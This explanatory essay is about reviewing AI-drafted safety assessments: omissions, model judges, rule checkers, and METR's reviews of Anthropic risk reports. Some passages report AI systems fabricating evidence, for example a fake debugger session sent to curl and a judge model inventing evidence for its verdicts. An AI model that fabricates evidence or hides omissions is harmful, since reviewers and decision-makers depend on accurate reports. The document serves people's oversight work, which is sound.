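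The model also assumes that 30% of the effort finds 30% as many hazards, although the first hour of a search usually finds more than the last. Suppose that each hour finds the same share of the remaining hazards, and that a full search finds 85% of all hazards. In 18% of the usual time (0.3 × 0.6), the reviewer then finds 29% of the hazards (1 − 0.15^0.18) rather than the model's 15%. With the other numbers unchanged, the final result rises only from 68% to 71%.

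The model doesn't account for false claims. A draft with 65 real hazards scores 65% whether it also lists no imaginary hazards or a hundred, and the model counts time spent checking the draft as time lost. In practice, that checking is how a reviewer would discover that a draft refers to a valve that doesn't exist. The model is best read as an account of omissions, and a reviewer who stopped checking because of it would trade omissions for false claims.

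### Why a missing hazard is harder to notice

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone accepts false output, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice what the machine missed. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) uses these terms for AI-written text. A missing hazard gives the reader nothing to look up, and the reader may also assume it was left out for a reason. If a worksheet lists 40 hazards at the battery warehouse but not toxic gas, it looks as if somebody considered gas and ruled it out.

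Wrong output can also make people overlook problems they could find on their own. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research on software that marks suspicious areas on scans. Incorrect prompts from the software led readers to miss cancers they had identified without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people working in aviation and monitoring have also overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag.

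Making an AI more cautious doesn't necessarily help. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) studied clinicians using an AI that withholds predictions when it is unsure. A safety report that states only what its author is sure of could also cause reviewers to miss more problems, if they take its omissions to mean there are none.

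Omissions are also common. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the study found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The researchers could measure omissions because they knew what had been said in each consultation. Omissions from a hazard analysis can't be measured this way, because nobody has a complete list of the ways people can get hurt in a warehouse.

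### Finding what the draft left out

A reviewer can make a substitute for the original by listing the hazards before opening the draft. After an hour with the site plan, and preferably a visit, the reviewer might have 20 hazards for the warehouse, including a forklift puncturing a pallet of batteries and a fire reigniting the next day. Because the reviewer writes the list first, the draft can't influence what goes on it. The list also helps against self-doubt, because the reviewer has to give a reason for crossing a hazard out.

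Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the draft contains 30 hazards after the reviewer has removed the false ones, and 15 of them are also on the reviewer's list of 20. The draft therefore includes 75% of the reviewer's hazards. If it includes the same share of all hazards, there are about 40 in total (30 / 0.75). The two lists together contain 35, so about five are probably missing from both.

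This estimate is likely too low. It assumes that being on one list makes a hazard no more likely to be on the other, but an engineer and a model will both think of overheating cells. The sample is also small, so a draft that found 15 of 20 hazards could cover anywhere from about 51% to 91% of them all. The hazards only on the reviewer's list are more useful than the total. If most of them concern people, such as night cleaners or untrained temporary staff, the reviewer knows where to search next.

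Tests of AI systems can also point to likely gaps. AI scribes' notes most often omitted patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms, so *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* advises doctors to concentrate on those. For hazard analyses, the tests described earlier suggest looking at combinations of conditions that are individually harmless. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to propose accident scenarios, and it advises readers to treat the results as candidates because the model's help could have skewed which scenarios the safety analysts considered.

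A reviewer can check the draft against incident records, which neither the reviewer nor the model wrote. For each past fire or near miss at a similar site, the reviewer checks whether the draft includes the hazard that caused it. If the draft covers seven of twelve incidents, the reviewer can add the hazards from the other five and probably see what kind of hazard the draft tends to miss. Well-known accidents make a weak test because they were probably in the model's training data. The company's own log of near misses is better, provided that nobody gave it to the model.

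Companies often withhold such records from outsiders because they worry about liability and trade secrets, as Siddique points out. A regulator or insurer may be able to demand them. The records contain only what has already gone wrong, so they are least useful for a new kind of battery or robot. There, the reviewer has to rely more on the list made before reading.

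## Can another AI model do the checking?

Another model can do part of the checking. Language models that grade or check another model's text, called model judges, come close to experts when they can compare a draft with a trusted answer. When they judged research proposals without a trusted answer, nearly all did no better than guessing. A new safety assessment seldom comes with a trusted answer, so a model checker is more useful for comparing single claims with documents than for deciding whether the whole assessment is sound.

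### Comparing a draft with an expert's answer

The SAFARI test of car hazards needed a judge for the written answers because two correct descriptions of an accident can use different words. Wu and colleagues gave the judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, the driving situation, the engineers' answer and the model's answer. To test the judge, they also had certified safety engineers rate 180 of the outputs. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares how two sets of ratings rank the same items. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

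The correlation between the AI judge's grades and the engineers' grades was 0.95 for safety goals, 0.94 for the people at risk, 0.89 for physical consequences and 0.81 for the causal chain of the accident. These correlations are high, but they don't show that the judge's grades are right. A judge that graded every answer one point higher than the engineers did would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

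The same limitation affects a check for favouritism. Model judges sometimes prefer text from their own family of models, so Wu and colleagues had both Qwen3.6-Max and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grade outputs from two Qwen models. The two judges' correlations with the engineers never differed by more than 0.027. But if the Qwen judge had scored every output half a point higher, its correlation would have stayed the same. Comparing the judges' average scores would be a better test.

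A team that needs an AI draft for a new warehouse won't have an expert's analysis to compare it with, but a partial reference can still help. A reviewer can list 20 hazards before opening the draft, then ask a model which of them the draft covers, even if the wording differs. The SAFARI judge did well at a similar task.

Without a reference to compare against, a model judge is unlikely to notice an omission. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) that the only way so far to check for omissions is to compare the output with its source by hand. They add that most reported successes for model judges in safety-critical work involve sorting items into categories, where there is nothing to leave out.

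Their example is a risk assessment before surgery. Patients who once took bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can suffer fatal lung damage years later from the high oxygen levels routinely used under anaesthesia. An assessment that leaves out the bleomycin still reads well. A judge model that sees only the assessment can't detect the omission, but one that also has the patient's record could, if it picks out one old prescription.

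### Judging without an answer

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, a test from August 2026, measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The proposals describe experiments that nobody has run, so the test uses experts' preferences in place of a correct answer. The team built it in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question.
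3. The four split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, with strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart. After a limit of ten pairs per proposal, 92 pairs remained.

A model has to pick which of two proposals the researcher preferred, so random guessing would get 50%. To estimate how well an expert would do, the team compared the preferences with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, and the two agreed 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, got 60%. None of the other 18 was clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%.

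Even Fable 5's 60% could be luck, because if 19 models all guessed, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. Its score did rise from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it wasn't just guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs will usually give a score between about 40% and 60%, so the lowest score, 41%, doesn't mean that a model is worse than guessing.

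Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the low scores. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to. When the team hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

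Fable 5 got 69% on the other 74 pairs, according to the forum post that accompanied *TASTE*. If that figure and the overall 60% come from comparable runs, it got only about four of the 18 right, far fewer than it would by guessing. This is a bad sign for safety reviews because filler usually answers the request very well, so a judge that rewards this may prefer filler to a grounded report that says half of the evidence is missing.

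Readers of the post objected that the comparison favoured the researchers, because they had discussed the proposals in pairs and the models had not. The team accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before the discussions, the researchers had agreed with each other only 53% of the time, counting scores at every level of confidence. The results therefore reflect the difficulty of such judgements as much as the models' ability.

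Models do much better when they can find out whether they were right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and let them design experiments, see the measured results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 wasn't among the models in the TASTE test, and designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a checker should get something to test, such as a program to run or a log to search, whenever the assessment allows it.

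### Rules about wording

A simpler kind of checker applies fixed rules to the text. Constitutional Meta-STPA, the hazard analysis tool from Tetteh and colleagues that makes a model fill a slot for every command, also runs eight such checks on the finished draft. Its "constitution" is a list of 29 principles given to the model as instructions, and the checks enforce some of them in code. If a draft fails, the engineer can still read it, but the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are fixed or the engineer records a reason to override them.

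The table applies four of the checks to the battery warehouse.

| Check | Text that fails | Ungrounded text that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "The sprinklers shall respond in a timely manner" | "The sprinklers shall reach 8 bar within 30 seconds", when nobody knows what the pump can deliver |
| Overconfidence | "This analysis is complete" | "Further hazards may exist", at the end of every draft |
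| Unverified standards | A standard that isn't on the tool's list | A real standard that the warehouse doesn't meet |
| Confidence and evidence | A hazard with neither | "Confidence: high, based on the May test", when there was no test |

The rules are useful against careless drafts. An invented standard is a serious fault, and people can later test a requirement that includes a number. Fixed rules also apply however persuasive the writing is, so a paragraph containing the word "adequate" fails even if it is well argued.

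But the checks test the form of a claim, and a model can pass them all without any information about the building. They can also penalise honest observations. "The valve looked corroded and needs timely replacement" is evidence if an inspector wrote it, but it contains a forbidden word. And because the tool holds back drafts that fail, nearly every exported draft has passed, so a reader learns almost nothing from a pass about whether the draft is grounded.

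Tetteh and colleagues also tested the instructions on 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfident verdicts. The 21 principles about how to write an analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. Specific instructions seem to change what a model writes, but the team wrote its own scoring rules, and no practising safety engineers scored the answers.

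### Agreement that chance can't explain

Tetteh and colleagues used a separate keyword scanner to look for signs of each of the 29 principles in the drafts. Because rewording can defeat a keyword search, they also had GPT-4o judge the same drafts. The scanner and GPT-4o agreed with a kappa of 0.39.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two checkers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

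Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two checkers each approve half of 100 claims. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so if they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. If each approves 90% of the claims, they would agree on about 82% by chance and would need to agree on about 89% to reach the same kappa. A supplier who advertises "89% agreement with experts" may therefore have a checker that does little more than approve nearly everything.

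Tetteh and colleagues call 0.39 moderate, but it is only fair on a widely used scale. Of the 21 principles about writing, the scanner found 12 or 13 in each set of drafts, while the judge found anywhere from 5 to 21 and sometimes made up the evidence for its verdict. But when the team expanded the description of one system from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the scanner went from finding three of the other eight principles to finding all eight. Neither method has been compared with experts' judgements, so the disagreement shows that at least one is often wrong, but not which.

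### Invented criticism

An AI checker can also invent problems. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 3,900 papers from two leading AI conferences. The AI reviewers were correct less often than people and prone to hallucinations, though reasoning models did better at backing up their comments. In a safety review, a hallucinated comment might be that the report gives no date for the sprinkler test, when the date is on page 12. A human reviewer can dismiss that in a minute. A comment such as "racks of this kind are often overloaded" takes much longer to deal with, because it gives no source and might be true.

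Human reviews are not a reliable standard either. Deng and colleagues found at least one mistake in 37% of them, counting a comment as mistaken if the paper's authors disputed it and the senior reviewer's summary supported them. Most of these disputes came from misunderstandings or details the reviewer had missed. The 37% figure is approximate because language models sorted the comments and the summaries were often brief. The average reviewer also commented on only five of 23 possible topics, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered nine. An AI comment that no human made may therefore be valid, but a test that measures only agreement with people would count it as an error.

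### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their misses are independent, together they will miss 0.8% of false claims. If they all miss the same claims, together they will still miss 20%, so the second and third checkers add nothing.

The experiments by Tetteh and colleagues provide a small test of whether different models leave the same gaps. Four models from three companies analysed the same system, and the scanner found 9, 12, 15 and 17 of the 21 writing principles in their analyses. If the gaps had been unrelated, about 0.3 principles would have been expected to be missing from all four analyses, but four were. The three weaker models covered nothing that the best one had missed.

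The scanner may have failed to recognise some of the four. But in another run, two Claude models covered 18 principles between them, so at least one of the four could be found. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from mostly old models and a single system. It is unsurprising, though, because models learn from much of the same text and probably find the same things difficult.

A shared lack of evidence is easier to predict. If the folder contains no sprinkler test, a second model with the same folder can't determine whether the sprinklers work, however different its training was. It may flag that the first model had no basis for its claim, but if it agrees that the sprinklers work, it is also guessing. Rechecking by the same model has a similar weakness, as with the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, only one of which was real.

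Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. Clegg and colleagues propose sending a critical judgement to a person whenever the model judges differ too much. Tetteh and colleagues' tool also reports disagreements to the engineer instead of averaging them out. Its first version reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. The current version compares words and still misses many matches that a comparison of meanings would find, so an engineer should read a few of the reported disagreements before trusting the count.

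### Asking for reasons the argument might fail

A reviewer can ask a model for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a safety argument, instead of asking whether the argument is sound. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Fourteen dealt with safety arguments and defeaters, and nine of those relied mainly on prompts, without added documents or special training. The researchers see promise in using models as critics, and suggest that similar methods could help experts review the hazards and safety measures of medical devices.

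Suppose the warehouse report argues that the sprinklers will hold a fire to one bay because they passed a test in May. A model might reply with four doubts:

- The test may have covered the building next door.
- The batteries may now stand higher than they did in May.
- The test may have used mains pressure, which drops in summer.
- Sprinklers that contain burning cardboard may not contain burning batteries.

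Asking the model to list its doubts gives the reviewer specific things to look up, which a verdict of "sound" or "unsound" does not. It also makes it harder for the model to please the author by approving everything.

A model can think of doubts about any argument, which makes it a weaker checker. If it raises the first doubt for 90% of reports that cite the wrong building and 85% of those that cite the right one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. The doubt is a sensible question, but it barely helps distinguish the wrong reports from the right ones. It becomes evidence when the model has the test log and can point to the line where "Building B" appears.

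### What a cheap checker is good for

The best argument for using models as checkers is that they are cheap. Tetteh and colleagues spent only tens of dollars on model use for all their experiments. At that price, a model can compare every claim in a report with the files, a job few organisations would pay a person to do.

Suppose a report makes 200 claims, and the files don't support 20 of them. A reviewer who needs 15 minutes per claim can check 30 in a day and will find about three of the 20. Now suppose a model checks all 200, flags 60% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15% of the others. That makes 39 flags, 12 of them correct. If the model quotes the passage that conflicts with each flagged claim, or names the file that should contain the evidence, the reviewer might need only five minutes per flag. The reviewer would then find 12 unsupported claims in a little over three hours,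 instead of about three in a day.

These numbers are hypothetical, but the advantage holds even if the checker isn't especially good, as long as the reviewer can confirm its flags quickly. A comment such as "this rating seems too low" can't be confirmed quickly, because the reviewer has to redo the rating. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose attaching the source evidence, assumptions and results of any checks to each AI-generated safety item, so that an expert can inspect them before accepting the item. They plan to evaluate the idea on medical devices.

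In the example, the model passes 161 claims, and eight of them are still unsupported. A pass lowers the chance that a claim is unsupported from 10% to about 5%, which may be good enough for a remark about staff training. It isn't good enough for the claim that the sprinklers will keep a fire within one bay, so a person should check that claim whether or not the model flags it.

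## How should a review be arranged so that problems surface before the decision?

A reviewer should list the hazards before reading the draft, then check every decisive claim against its original record, and hold the document back until someone has dealt with the gaps. The order matters because a reviewer who has already read the draft can't make an independent list, and one who recalculates a figure before tracing its source may do the sum correctly with measurements from another building.

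The hours in the table are assumptions for an assessment with 60 claims, four of them decisive, whose author can supply the records.

| Step | What it catches | Reviewer's time | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards before opening the draft | Missing hazards | 8 hours, including a site visit | Indirect, from other fields |
| Mark the decisive claims | Effort wasted on claims that don't matter | 1 hour | Arithmetic |
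| Trace claims to their original records | Invented facts, and real sources that don't support the claim | 6.5 hours | Real cases |
| Recompute the numbers | Conclusions that don't follow from the figures | 1.5 hours | Real cases |
| Ask what evidence would have reversed the conclusion | Filler | 1 hour | One real case |
| Withhold the document while any item is open | Known problems that would reach the decision-maker anyway | Little, but the delay may last weeks | Some use, few results |

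A real case in which a step exposed an error shows that the step can work, but not how often it would miss one.

### An invented example

Kestrel Yard is an invented battery store in Unit 3 of an invented industrial estate. Suppose a consultant has had a language model draft a 60-claim assessment of it, with this summary:

> Kestrel Yard can safely store 300 pallets of lithium batteries. The sprinkler main delivered 8.1 bar in the test of 14 May. The tank can feed the sprinklers for 90 minutes, and the fire brigade will have connected its own supply by then. The wall between the store and the offices will hold back a fire for two hours. Good housekeeping makes a fire unlikely.

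The reviewer spends a day at the site and lists 15 hazards before opening the draft. One is a stack of damaged e-bike batteries, returned by customers, beside the loading door. The draft covers 12 of the 15 and includes two the reviewer had not thought of, but it doesn't mention the returned batteries, which become the first open item.

Siddique recommends a version of this in which the engineer finishes a list alone and then asks the AI what is missing. In the competence-shadow model, this finds 90% of hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone, but the model's inputs are guesses. Siddique also cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when the procedure forces them to think for themselves. That is encouraging, though they didn't test it on hazard analysis.

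The reviewer then marks the decisive claims among the 60. There are four, about pressure, water, the wall and the likelihood of fire.

Some decisive claims are easy to overlook because the author takes them for granted. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low. That conclusion depends on the further premise that models will be able to automate AI research before they can automate dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought the premise was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

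### Why a random sample isn't enough

If an assessment has N claims, b of them ungrounded, and the reviewer checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one ungrounded claim is

1 − C(N − b, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n claims from N. For 60 claims and a sample of 10, it is easier to work out the chance that every ungrounded claim escapes. If there are two, the first escapes with probability 50/60 and the second with probability 49/59. Multiplied together, these come to 69%, so the reviewer has a 31% chance of finding at least one. If there are six, the product runs from 50/60 to 45/55 and comes to 32%, which leaves a 68% chance of finding one.

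| Claims checked, out of 60 | Six ungrounded | Two ungrounded | One ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 31% | 17% |
| 20 | 92% | 56% | 33% |
| 30 | 99% | 75% | 50% |
| 40 | over 99% | 89% | 67% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises an ungrounded claim on checking it, which the experiments with doctors suggest is optimistic.

Random sampling works well when faults are common and the reviewer only needs to find one. But a single ungrounded decisive claim leaves the recommendation unsupported, and a sample of 10 claims has only a one in six chance of including it. At Kestrel Yard, three of the four decisive claims will turn out to be ungrounded. A sample of 10 has a 43% chance of including at least one of them and about a one in 285 chance of including all three. Checking the four decisive claims takes fewer checks and covers all three.

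Sampling the other 56 claims shows how carefully the author worked and may catch a decisive claim that the reviewer failed to mark. A clean sample of 10 is limited evidence, since it would still occur about 5% of the time if 13 of the 56 claims were ungrounded. If two of the 10 fail, the best estimate is that about 11 of the 56 are ungrounded, so the reviewer should send the whole set back for the author to trace, not just those two. The reviewer should choose the sample with a random-number generator, because an author who knows that reviewers always read the first chapter will take most care over it.

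### Tracing claims to the original record

The sprinkler claim passes. The contractor's log records a reading of 8.1 bar for the main in Unit 3 on 14 May, and the contractor confirms by phone that she took it.

The claim about the wall in Unit 3 fails. The certificate is genuine and gives a two-hour rating, but the attached plan marks a wall in Unit 4. The Unit 3 wall may be just as good, but nobody has shown that it is.

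Evidence supplied with a document can be fabricated, so it can't replace a check against the original record. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Daniel Stenberg of curl discussed a report from May 2025. The report claimed a new way to attack curl's code for HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The debugger session was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist, which a search of curl's code would have shown in seconds. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

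METR's review of the February report shows what tracing can find in a much more careful document. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, but five had initially given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misread the question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. When METR asked about the follow-up, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic could accurately have written that 15 participants thought it unlikely and one had not given a direct answer.

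One missing answer out of 16 didn't change METR's view of the risk. Anthropic's follow-up is more worrying, because the company contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If two of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. A reviewer of any assessment can ask whether the author checked the welcome results as carefully as the unwelcome ones.

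### Redoing the sums and looking for the reversal

The claim about water at Kestrel Yard is based on two figures from the draft's appendix, and both match the records. The tank holds 180,000 litres and the sprinklers use 3,000 litres a minute, so the water would last 60 minutes, not the 90 stated in the summary.

The consultant might reply that a fire would set off only half the sprinklers, so the water would last 120 minutes. That could be right, but the conclusion would then depend on how many sprinklers a battery fire would open, and the draft contains no evidence on that. Recomputing often exposes assumptions like this one.

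It can also expose a summary that is accurate but misleading. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is below 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

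Reviewers also need to test how much METR's own headline figure depends on the choice of analysis. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A reviewer who only repeated the main calculation would have confirmed 1.9 without discovering that range.

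The last decisive claim in the Kestrel Yard assessment is that good housekeeping makes a fire unlikely. It contains no number and cites no record, so the reviewer asks the consultant what evidence would have led him to call a fire likely. He can't name any. The reviewer then adds a note about the damaged batteries by the loading door to the model's files and reruns it. The new draft still includes the claim that good housekeeping makes a fire unlikely, so the reviewer concludes that the claim is filler.

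Asking the same question reveals the main weakness of Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 reassuring answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

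Before anyone collects the evidence, it is best to ask what would reverse the conclusion. If the consultant had written in April that he would refuse approval below 6 bar, he could not have explained away a reading of 5 bar in May.

### Holding the document back

The Kestrel Yard assessment now has four open items, and each needs a particular kind of evidence to close it:

- Returned batteries: a hazard entry, and a decision about where to keep them.
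- The wall: a certificate or an inspection for Unit 3.
- The water: a larger tank, or written confirmation that the brigade can connect its supply within 60 minutes.
- The likelihood of fire: incident and inspection records, or a statement that nobody knows.

The store may well prove safe, but the summary should not go to whoever will approve it until the consultant has done this. A better-written explanation doesn't close an item. When the advisory group in Birmingham asked the police for a clearer rationale, it received more false statements.

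Software can help enforce the rule, as Tetteh and colleagues' tool does by blocking the export of a failed draft, but a person must also have the authority to say no. The rule must also cover fixed deadlines. If the decision is due on Friday and the wall is still an open item, the decision-maker should see that on the first page.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how easily a review can come too late. METR started its official review of the February report on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. The wording about "none of the participants" was already public, so METR wrote two versions, one on the report as published and one on the report as Anthropic was expected to correct it.

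METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It relied heavily on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The months of public use came after the model's release, so they could not have informed the decision to release it.

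*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out together with an internal review and one by METR, so readers could see the criticism from the first day. But the reviews still came after the decision to deploy, because the report covered models that Anthropic had already deployed.

### Disclosure, penalties and logs

Institutions have tried several rules to improve the submissions that reach reviewers. The simplest is to make authors declare whether they used AI. Stenberg added this question to curl's submission form, and according to Brockmeier, it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting AI use. Stenberg also tried banning people, who could open a new account the next day, and public shaming, which helped a little. Disclosure works badly when admitting AI use brings only suspicion. It may work better among consultants who sign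 their names and want more work, but reviewers still can't tell from an honest answer which claims have evidence behind them.

Penalties for fabricated references are becoming stricter. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks, and its organisers issued a statement on rejecting papers for this. arXiv is introducing bans for researchers who use such references. Badalova and Mayr, who mention both measures, also tested checking tools and got false alarms, so a person has to confirm each case.

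A penalty gives authors a useful reason to check that their sources exist, but no reason to find better evidence. Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, suggests embedding official publication data in each paper so that a program can verify the references at once, but doubts that this would achieve much. He compares it to a cargo cult carving more convincing wooden headphones, because a paper can have accurate references that its author never needed.

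One proposal is that journals ask for fewer references and for an archived record of the AI-assisted literature search, including the queries, the works retrieved and the analysis. A similar log for a safety assessment would contain the request, the files the model opened or failed to open, and the drafts the author threw away. A reviewer could see from it that the client had asked for approval by Monday, or that the consultant had thrown away nineteen drafts and kept the twentieth.

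A log would also help with a problem that Siddique raises about certification. Two hazard worksheets can look identical even though engineers thought hard about one and only edited an AI draft for the other. Siddique wants assessors to ask who did the first analysis, and how many of the listed hazards came from the AI with only light human editing. Logs take little effort to keep, though they may contain confidential material. Their main weakness is that an author can leave things out. For example, the use of Copilot at West Midlands Police was unauthorised, so nobody was likely to record it. Spinellis proposes the idea but reports no trial of it.

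Another possibility is to charge people for weak submissions. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 to report a bug and paying $20 if it is real. If a finding has probability p of being real, the reporter would expect to gain 20p − 10 dollars, so reporting pays only if p is above one half. With a reward and no fee, it pays at almost any probability. The drawback, as Stenberg pointed out to another project's maintainer, is that every way of limiting bad reports also makes it harder to send good ones.

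### Outside reviewers with inside access

A more demanding rule is to let outsiders examine the evidence behind an assessment. The best-documented example is METR's work on the August 2026 report. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and the private version of the report, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free.

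In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report had understated the acceleration. Its phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was well written, specific and close to the company's central estimate. A reader needed the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure, to see the problem. Human authors can soften a summary this way as easily as a language model can.

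What a review can establish depends heavily on how much access the reviewers have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR. They had the internal report but not the records behind it, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Their terms let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. Reviewers with that level of access can check the reasoning and compare one passage with another, but they can't discover that a survey answer is missing.

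Even the deeper review gave readers little evidence they could check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say where redactions mattered and could freely share its main conclusions. According to Brinsa, METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Relying on METR is still better than relying on the company alone, because METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

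The timing was also poor. METR published on 5 November, when the models it was writing about had existed for more than three months. That is a long time if a company's models are speeding up its research. Giving reviewers continuous access from one report to the next would help, because they would already know the records when a new draft arrived.

### Does checking cost more than the draft saved?

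One objection to spending 18 hours on review is that it cancels the benefit of having a model write the assessment in minutes. Something like this happened to curl in 2025, when reports took almost no effort to send but each one took the team hours to handle.

The review takes this long partly because the reviewer is doing work that was skipped in the draft. Suppose an engineer would have spent two days inspecting Kestrel Yard and reading its files, then three days writing. Using the model saves the three days of writing. If the consultant also skipped the two days of inspection and reading, the reviewer has to do that work instead, which takes roughly 18 hours. An author who did this work and attached the test log and the right certificate to each claim would cut the reviewer's time considerably.

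The reviewer can also stop early. Once three of the four decisive claims have failed, the reviewer has no reason to sample the other 56 and returns the draft to the author, who does the next round of tracing.

Whether the review is worth its remaining cost depends on how much harm an unsafe approval would do. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the writer of filler approved 75 more unsafe ones than the grounded assessor, so a review that turned filler into a grounded assessment would prevent those 75 approvals. At £100 an hour, 18 hours cost £1,800 per system, so the review would pay for itself if an unsafe approval cost more than £24,000 on average (1,800 / 0.075). If one unsafe store in 50 eventually burned down, the fire would have to cost more than £1.2 million. A fire in a building with 300 pallets of lithium batteries and an office next door could easily cost that much. These inputs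 are invented, and a real review would miss some faults, so an unsafe approval would have to cost more than this to justify it.

For a small store with a few boxes of batteries, checking the whole assessment could cost more than it is worth. The owner could check only the one or two claims that matter most, or do without the assessment. An assessment that nobody can afford to check is worth little as evidence, and writing a short note that lists what nobody has inspected would be cheaper and more honest.

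According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's review took about 27 person-weeks and covered one subject in a 186-page set of documents. Few organisations could justify that much work, but frontier AI developers probably can, because the decisions involved affect many people outside the company.

Managers can also reduce review time without anyone arguing for it. Siddique gives the example of managers who cut the time for a safety analysis from 40 hours to 24 once an AI does the drafting. The finished document looks no worse, so they see no reason not to cut the time again. An organisation can guard against this by fixing the review hours before anyone sees a draft and requiring whoever shortens them to sign for the change as a safety decision.
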